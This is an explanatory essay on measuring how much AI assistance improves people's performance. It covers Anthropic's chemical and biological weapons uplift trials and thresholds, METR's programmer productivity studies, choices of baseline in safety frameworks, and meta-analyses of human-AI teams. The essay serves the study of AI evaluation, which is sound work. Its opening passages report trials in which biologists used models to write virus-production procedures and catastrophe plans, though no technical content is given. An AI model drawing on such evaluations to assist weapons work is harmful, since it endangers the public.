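Anthropic uses trials like these to help decide how tightly to restrict a new model. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could be far more destructive.

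The most informative recent trial appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a safety report. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a known virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Six people had only the internet, 10 had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

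The procedures written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 fatal errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet group. Nobody produced one that would have worked. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Five procedures that the model wrote without a person averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists added little or nothing to what the AI could do alone.

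An earlier group of 10 people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the next group averaged with the newer Opus 4.6. This may not mean the model got worse, because the earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later group had three. A difference of one error between groups this small could also easily arise without any change in the AI. In the internet group, one person making six more errors would raise the average by a full point.

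In a second exercise, 10 biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders judged how much the AI had contributed and whether the plan would work. No plan rated highly on both, and the graders thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. The system card describes no group that attempted this without the model, so the graders' judgment of the AI's contribution rests on an informed guess about what these biologists would have written alone.

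The protocol trial's result was well below its threshold, but Anthropic said it was hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied the corresponding protections anyway. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, based partly on the catastrophe exercise and partly on ratings of the model's help by more than a dozen experts. For a risk this severe, it is reasonable to give a reassuring result from a small trial less weight than a worrying one.

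The definition of CB-2 also changed. In April it covered a model that could "significantly help" teams develop new weapons, though Anthropic admitted that, taken literally, this already applied to many models. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. By September the test was whether a model could replace the few specialists such a project would depend on.

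The two definitions call for different experiments. Researchers need a group working without the model to find out whether it helps, but they can test whether it replaces specialists by giving it to everyone and seeing whether non-specialists do as well as specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an experiment of the second kind that Anthropic ran in September. Five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease.

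The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that AI largely closed the gap in this exercise. It still concluded that the model was below CB-2, because the model produced few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Five teams are too few to settle the matter either way, and the gap between specialists and non-specialists might also have been small without the AI.

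*Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no outside body checked it. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that isn't at the frontier because it thinks they probably wouldn't change the assessment. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model in the same category as Mythos 5.1, from which it differed only modestly.

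The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the model's system card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided the model was below CB-2.

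People's statements about what they could have done without AI are much weaker evidence than a comparison group. In the Active Site study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced, and the measured effect was modest. Participants in November may well have been right that 16 hours was too short, but a group working without the model would have shown how far people could get in that time, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

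Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what number would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. The April protocol trial at least had a stated threshold, so outsiders can see how far the result fell short, even if the company was free to decide otherwise.

### From the average to one person

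A well-run trial estimates the average effect of a particular AI on a particular group doing a particular task. Developers often need this estimate, because a decision to release a model affects everyone who might use it. But the average may be far from the effect on a given user, as Holland warned.

The average effect in the cell culture trial doesn't show how many novices AI helped or harmed. Even if the observed success rates, 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, were exact, AI could have made the difference for 13.5% of novices and harmed none. The same rates would also appear if 44.7% of novices succeeded only with AI and 31.2% succeeded only without it, perhaps because bad advice misled them. Any mixture between these extremes fits too. A larger trial of the same design wouldn't narrow the range, because each person would still be in only one group.

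Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on a person's reasoning ability, experience in biology or experience with AI, and found no clear sign that it did. With 153 people, the test could reliably detect only large differences. The result gives an assistant no good reason to expect more uplift for one novice than another, but it doesn't show that their uplift is the same.

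Trials also provide little evidence of what practised users will be able to do. Active Site's participants had a four-hour course in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because users will get better at using AI and developers will build easier tools around it. In the computer study, the models' own scores show that there was room for such gains. A user who learned when to trust the AI could do much better with the same model.

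In the Active Site trial, most novices with mid-2025 models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which is a useful starting point. However, those models were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis suggests that newer models would give better advice at a step where many people failed. The 1.42 is therefore best read as applying to mid-2025 models, and a developer deciding about a model today would need to run the trial again.

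## Choosing the comparison when few people work without AI

Ana's uplift of 45 points compares the assistant with having no AI, without specifying whether she can look things up online. Suppose her chance is 30% with only the court's forms and leaflets, 45% with a search engine, and 72% with last year's version of the assistant. Her chance with the current assistant is 75%, whichever comparison we choose.

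| What Ana has instead | Her chance with it | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and leaflets | 30% | 45 points | 2.5 |
| A search engine | 45% | 30 points | 1.7 |
| Last year's assistant | 72% | 3 points | 1.04 |

All three rows are correct, but they suit different decisions. If Ana is deciding whether to pay for the newer version, only the 3 points matter. A tenants' charity that now hands out leaflets might care about the 45 points, unless most of its tenants already use a free chatbot.

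Researchers and companies don't agree on a standard comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote a definition that compares AI with "status quo tools", such as internet search. A few years ago, such tools were fairly typical of how programmers worked. Now the status quo for many programmers is an AI that writes much of their code, and trials have had trouble finding programmers for the group that works without AI.

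### A slowdown the developers didn't notice

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known of these trials between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

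On a job that would take 100 minutes by hand, they took about 119 minutes with AI but thought it had cut their time by 20%. This mistake is easy to make because someone who uses AI for a task knows roughly how long it took but has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

The 19% comes from a few people working on code they knew very well, and other programmers could get quite different results. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The results range from a 55% cut in time to almost three times as long, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. The assumed amount of variation comes from other fields, so the range is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to assume the 19% applies to programmers in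 general.

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they show larger gains. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed their work, and the median answers were that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. When asked to look back to March 2025, when the trial was under way, they put the increase in value at 1.3 times. These workers may do very different work from the sixteen developers in the trial, so the trial doesn't prove them wrong. But METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the gains, and people who haven't worked without AI for a year have to rely on increasingly old memories for the comparison.

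### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These results suggest that AI had started to help, although both intervals include zero.

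The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Others took part but kept some tasks out of the trial, which 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they did. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts 70 of them to nine hours and the other 30 to two, so her average with AI is 6.9 hours, a saving of 31%. She knows that any task she submits to the researchers has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI. She accepts the risk of spending an extra hour on each of the 70, but not an extra eight hours on each of the 30, so she does those 30 with AI and never tells the researchers about them. The researchers then randomize the 70 tasks correctly, compare ten hours with nine,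 and report a saving of 10%.

The randomization worked, so 10% is the right estimate for the tasks she submitted, though a poor one for her job as a whole. The same problem arises when a developer declines to join the trial. If AI halves one person's working time and saves another person 5%, and only the second is willing to work without it, the trial's estimate will be close to 5%.

Pay also affects refusals. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, and some people who would work eight tedious hours for the higher rate won't do it for the lower one. The rise in refusals is therefore not a clean measure of how much AI had improved.

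Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the tasks left in the no-AI group are easier than those in the AI group. This biases the comparison even among the submitted tasks, and again makes AI look less useful than it is. METR also had trouble counting hours, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

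METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides a partial check. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks in the second trial, but 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. The developers' predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. But developers still greatly overestimated the speed-up, at least for the tasks they were willing to submit.

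METR has considered randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Nobody could then hold back selected tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part, because half would lose AI completely. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more of them to join.

Even with full cooperation, evaluators would still have to choose which tasks to compare. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour. It would have taken ten hours by hand, and she wouldn't have bothered. AI made her ten times as fast at a task she does now, but if the dashboard is worth two hours of her usual work, AI only doubled the value of that hour. It may have barely sped up her older tasks.

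### Comparing one model with another

In METR's newest study design, every participant uses AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to reduce the running time of a script that further trains an AI model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

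This avoids many of the earlier problems. Nobody chooses the tasks, and nobody has to give up AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to decline to take part. Counting only active human time also makes it less of a problem if people do other things while an agent works, although saving human hours may not get the script finished any sooner.

But the pilot no longer measures what AI adds to a person working without it. It would find the same 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6 whether Opus 4.6 helped these people or slowed them down. If Opus 4.6 already made them three times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them about 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 halved their speed, they are still slightly slower with Fable 5 than without AI. A repeat of the 2025 slowdown could go unnoticed in this design if it affected both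 groups equally.

A ratio of times can also exaggerate a small difference in results. Imagine that people with Opus 4.6 made most of their progress early and spent their last 3.6 hours taking one more minute off the script's running time. With a model that kept the script one minute faster throughout, they would reach the same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.8. That gain is valuable if the last minute matters, but many users wouldn't notice it.

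A US export control directive accidentally created another comparison between models. It cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that were accepted into a project within a week.

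Hua used the comparison group's shift over the same weeks to adjust for anything that affected everyone. After this adjustment, the share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the 297 developers had Fable 5 (interval from 1.4 lower to 4.3 higher). They proposed an average of 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Five other model upgrades had no clear benefit either. Together, they were associated with a fall of 0.9 points (from 1.9 lower to 0.2 higher), though developers chose when to switch to those models.

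Hua's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Before the model's release, about 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes were already accepted within a week, so there was little room for improvement. Developers merged 95% of their own changes in a sample of 2,019, so acceptance mostly shows that a developer was satisfied with their own work. A better model might have let them do the same work with less effort or take on harder tasks, and neither would appear in these figures. After access returned, the same users made only 27% of their changes with Fable 5, which also dilutes any effect.

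Hua's 1.4 and METR's 1.8 are consistent because they come from different comparisons. METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and measured how well a program ran, while Hua compared Fable 5 with the newer Opus 4.8 and counted accepted changes. Ana's 3 points over last year's assistant, like Hua's 1.4, compare one AI with another, so both figures can be small even if the benefit over having no AI is large.

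### Problems that researchers meet in other fields

In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who had met similar difficulties in biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The researchers' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Some gave the comparison group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so even a trial whose comparison group works "without AI" compares one kind of automation with another.

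Researchers who choose a comparison group without AI have to keep its members from using AI. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Suppose Ana's 45-point uplift were measured in a trial where a fifth of the comparison group secretly used the assistant. That group would win 39% of the time instead of 30%, and the measured uplift would fall to 36 points.

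Researchers can block websites, hand out restricted laptops, or keep the two groups apart so they don't swap tips. Some offer an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay or facing other penalties. If the researchers know that a fifth cheated, and the cheats are otherwise typical, they can divide 36 by 0.8 to recover the 45. Removing the cheats, as some interviewees suggested, is riskier because struggling people may be the most tempted to cheat. Prizes for good work make participants try harder, as people would in real life, but also make cheating more attractive.

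Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Two trials of the same model, run a year apart, could therefore give different results. Researchers can test people's skill beforehand and randomize separately among beginners and experienced users, so that the groups being compared have a similar mix of skill. They can also train everyone, though the result then applies to people with that training.

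The model may also change during the study. One team noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the product being tested has changed partway through. If it reaches only some of them, people in the same group no longer get the same treatment. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study. Researchers can't arrange this without the developers' help, and the longer they hold a model fixed, the more likely it is to be out of date when they publish, as happened with the biology trials.

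Participants also know whether they are using AI, and if they expect it to help, they may try harder or stop checking their work. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether to treat these expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. Their effects belong in a prediction of how Ana will do, since she will have expectations too. They are unwanted when researchers are ranking two models, but in that case the researchers could at least try to hide which model each person has.

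One suggested remedy is to use the staged releases that companies already make. If a company can't give everyone a new model at once, it could choose the first users by lottery, and researchers could compare them with those still waiting. The study would then include ordinary users doing their own work. This method suits comparisons between models better than comparisons with no AI, because the people waiting will usually keep using the old model.

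### Fixed and moving baselines in safety frameworks

AI companies face the same choice in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger protections. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical threats. It measures how much a model helps a novice relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A baseline of "existing tools" would change over time, because each new model becomes one of those tools as soon as people can use it.

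Many thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out. Whether they do can decide the result. If the threshold were a doubling of someone's chance of success, Ana's assistant would cross it when compared with leaflets but not with a search engine. McCaslin and colleagues want companies that report tests of dangerous capabilities to describe their comparison group, or to justify not having one and offer another reference point.

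The argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases compound. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.25. The first model raises it to only 2.5%, but after eight models it is about 12%, six times the starting level, even though no model helped much more than the one before. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Small trials make it worse. A trial with a few dozen people in each group would usually miss a 25% relative increase, so a company could truthfully report no significant uplift for all eight models.

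The argument for a moving baseline is that it reflects what withholding help would change today. If last year's assistant is free to download and gives a user a 72% chance of success, refusing access to the current one lowers the user's chance by only 3 points, from 75% to 72%. The current assistant's 45-point advantage over leaflets is irrelevant here, because this user would turn to last year's assistant instead. The refusal also affects everyone with a legitimate reason to ask. A baseline fixed in 2021 will also become less informative if every serious model exceeds it, because a company can no longer use it to identify which model needs the most care.

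But with a moving baseline, each company can use the others' assistants to justify its own. Three companies might each offer an assistant that gives a user a 75% chance of completing a harmful task, compared with 30% without AI. If one company refuses, the user can go to another and still have a 75% chance, so each company can correctly say that its own refusal makes no difference. If all three refuse, the chance falls to 30%. A fixed baseline therefore seems better for deciding when to trigger protections against catastrophic misuse. The moving baseline is more useful for judging a single refusal, provided the other assistants are available and will remain so.

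A fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year. Researchers can forbid AI during a trial, but they can't recreate the search engines of 2021 or recruit people who have spent the years since then without AI. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long tasks would have taken an unaided person in 2022, then paying people to do them with the latest AI. Writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might count as 80 hours. The post estimates that testing each model on 50 tasks that now take about an hour each would cost around $10,000. That is cheap enough to repeat, but the 80 hours is a guess, and METR's developers were wrong about how long unaided work would take. Timing some people on the tasks once without AI would give later comparisons a more reliable baseline.

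Company records allow comparisons with earlier years. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI-written code may well be longer, and the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company over those years.

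Researchers could also link trials, multiplying the uplift of each model over the previous one until they get back to a trial that had a group without AI. This requires the trials to use similar people and tasks, and the errors build up with each link. With four links, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.25, even if the errors were independent. An estimated tenfold uplift could then easily be fourfold or twentyfold.

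## Experiments comparing the person, the AI and the two together

Uplift doesn't show how well the AI would have done by itself. Suppose Ana's court instead decides small claims from documents, without a hearing. Her chance of winning is still 30% alone and 75% with the assistant, an uplift of 45 points. If the assistant would win 85% of the time by writing everything itself from her file, Ana's involvement lowers the chance of winning. If it would win only 60% of the time by itself, the two do better together than either does alone.

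People often merge two different claims when they say that humans and AI work better together. One is that the pair beats the person alone, which means that uplift is positive. The other is that the pair beats whichever of them does better alone, which is complementarity, or what many researchers call synergy. Ana only needs the first claim to be true, because the assistant can't appear in her place at a real hearing. The second matters to anyone who could hand the whole task to the AI.

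Complementarity is harder to achieve. On 100 questions, a person might get 60 right alone and an AI 70, with both right on 45, only the person right on 15, and only the AI right on 25. Someone who always copies the AI scores 70, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores 65 on average. To beat the AI, the person has to choose correctly in more than 25 of the 40 cases where only one of them is right. Choosing correctly in all 40 would give 85, and the pair can exceed that only by working out answers that neither would have reached alone.

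### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. With bell-shaped scores, a g of 0.5 means the average member of one group does better than about 69% of the other.

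People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

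One of the experiments used an AI with the same accuracy on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that people who are right only 55% of the time about whether a review is fake will usually be wrong when they disagree with an AI that is right 73% of the time. Even if they judged when to trust the AI as well as the people identifying birds did, they would have less to add.

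In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and these tasks showed a loss on average. Tasks where people created something showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the true effect could be zero.

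Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first release has 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

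There is much more evidence for the first of these findings than for the second. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether a pair achieved complementarity. The intervals from the two analyses also overlap, so comparing them doesn't show that complementarity has become rarer. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to test older models.

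Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons in the newer analysis. Dividing the work is a plausible cause, but the experiments differed in many other ways that might explain the result. If Ana supplies the facts and the assistant finds the relevant law, neither has to overrule the other on something the other does better.

The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 trials, and never told people whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included such feedback.

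Among experiments where the AI explained its answers, pairs did worse than the better partner alone if they got no feedback (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11), but tended to do better if they got it (g = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). The second estimate comes from 24 results, and no experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Still, it makes sense that an explanation is more useful to someone who can find out which explanations were wrong, which Ana may not be able to do until the judgment arrives.

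### When the AI's knowledge doesn't reach the user

A person and an AI together can also do much worse compared with the AI alone than these averages suggest. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever sources they normally would at home.

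When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, about 60 percentage points lower, and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

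The problem arose partly because people left out details the model needed and partly because they didn't take up its correct suggestions. Missing details can make a model's answers much worse even when no user is involved. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT incomplete questions like those people write when they try to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of its 94 answers correct. A model's score on complete case descriptions is therefore a poor estimate of how well it will answer a worried person's first message.

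Users with some training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis and none of the others did. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so training may not explain all of the difference in results. But medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, both of which members of the public found hard.

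### Consultants who gained on one task and lost on another

AI help can also leave people worse off than they would be alone. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half developed and marketed a new product. The others worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities.

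On the product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, finished about 25% faster and produced better results. Those who scored in the lower half on an earlier exercise improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The business problem had a correct answer, but finding it required combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, which GPT-4 missed even though it handled the numbers.

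| Business problem | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Rated coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The consultants with AI were wrong more often, but graders found their work more coherent. A user has little reason to suspect a mistake when the work reads better and took less time. The introduction to prompting seems to have made things worse, perhaps by making people trust the AI more, but with about 120 people in each group, the difference between 70.6% and 60% correct could be chance.

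Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. Their experiment shows that AI can lower the accuracy of skilled people at work they do regularly. It can't show how often this happens, because they deliberately chose a task the model would fail. They also used GPT-4 as it was in June 2023, and a current model might well find the hints. The frontier has moved since then, but users still can't tell which tasks fall outside it.

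### Separate abilities for working alone and with AI

Averages like these combine everyone who used AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (November 2026) ask whether some people are better than others at using AI, and whether those are simply the people who are better at the task. They reanalyzed ChatBench, a dataset of 667 people answering questions from a pool of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine more with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random. There were 11,008 answers in total, including those from a group that answered a second set alone.

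Different people got different questions, so a high score might only mean easy ones. To separate ability from difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Their model has one equation for each condition, where i is a person and j is a question:

Alone: P(correct) = L(θᵢ − βⱼ)

With AI: P(correct) = L(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

- L turns any number into a probability, using L(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73% and 2 into 88%.
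- θᵢ is the person's ability alone.
- βⱼ is how hard the question is for people working alone.
- κᵢ is the person's ability when working with the AI they have.
- γⱼ adjusts the difficulty for people who have AI, so it is lower for questions where AI is especially helpful.

Suppose someone's ability is θ = 0.2 alone and κ = 1.6 with AI. They face a question whose difficulty is β = 0.7 alone and β + γ = 0.6 with AI, where γ = −0.1. Their chance of answering correctly is L(0.2 − 0.7) = L(−0.5), or 38%, alone and L(1.6 − 0.6) = L(1), or 73%, with AI, where L is the logistic function. The person's "boost" is κ − θ = 1.4. One version of the model splits κ into a part for the person and a part for the AI, so that researchers can also use it to compare AI models.

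Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After adjusting for the questions and the people, access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and access to Llama raised it by 16. The models' own scores were 32 points apart, but the scores of people using them were only about six points apart. People always answered questions alone before they had AI, so practice might have explained some of the gain, but a group that worked alone both times did slightly worse the second time.

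Riedl and Weidmann present the 24- and 16-point gains as a measure of "synergy", but both compare pairs with people alone, so they measure uplift. They define synergy as the gain from the joint process that neither side's contribution explains by itself. This includes the gain when a person sensibly adopts an answer the AI already had, so a pair could show synergy in their sense while doing worse than the AI alone. In this dataset, the pairs also met the stricter standard, on average, of beating both the person alone and the AI alone. People with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o, and people with Llama beat people alone, who were better than Llama.

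### How far solo ability predicts ability with AI

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so solo ability would account for about 12% of the variation in ability with AI. But that estimate relies on three solo questions per person. Among people who answered six such questions, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), and solo ability would account for about 41%. The higher figure is probably the better guide because it uses more evidence about each person, but it still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

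AI helped weaker people most, and Riedl and Weidmann report that it shrank the skill gap by 59%, measured as variance, which uses squared distances from the average. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most readers mean by a gap, fell by about 35%. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

To find out what the better users did differently, Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate people's prompts for "theory of mind", meaning signs that the user was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to know. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how they did alone. The evidence is fairly weak, since the interval for the difference only just excludes zero (0.02 to 1.26). Riedl and Weidmann also acknowledge that a clear, complete prompt might earn a high rating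 and a good answer whether or not the user was thinking about the AI's knowledge.

### Whether people were just copying the AI

If people had only copied the AI, κ would mostly measure their willingness to copy. Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy. After they account for how often the AI gets each question right by itself, the standard deviation between people in how much AI helped them is still 73% as large. People also improved on questions the AI "could not solve alone". AI raised a person's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 69% on these questions, and from 50% to about 80% on questions it could solve alone. People who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other (a correlation of 0.80).

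The improvement on unsolved questions is less decisive than it sounds, because a question counts as unsolved even if the AI gets it right up to half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time, users can still copy a correct answer in many conversations. A user might also ask in a way that suits the model better than the test did.

Better evidence comes from 343 people who answered each question themselves before consulting the AI. Suppose someone can't tell who is right and keeps their own answer in 60% of disagreements. They will keep 60% of their correct answers and adopt 40% of the AI's correct ones, which adds up to 100%. Any other fixed rate gives the same total. Across 1,395 disagreements, the actual total was 147%, so people weren't copying blindly and had some ability to tell who was right. This is evidence that they chose well between two answers, but not that they came up with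 new ones.

Riedl and Weidmann also test whether pairs do better than they could by choosing between the partners' separate answers. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by deferring to the more accurate partner (0.9 to 8.1). The most skilled users of AI did 7 points better than a hypothetical pair that was right whenever either partner alone would have been (0.2 to 13.5). These gains suggest that some people worked out answers together with the AI, but the second interval starts close to zero, and both figures depend on modelled estimates of what each partner would have done alone.

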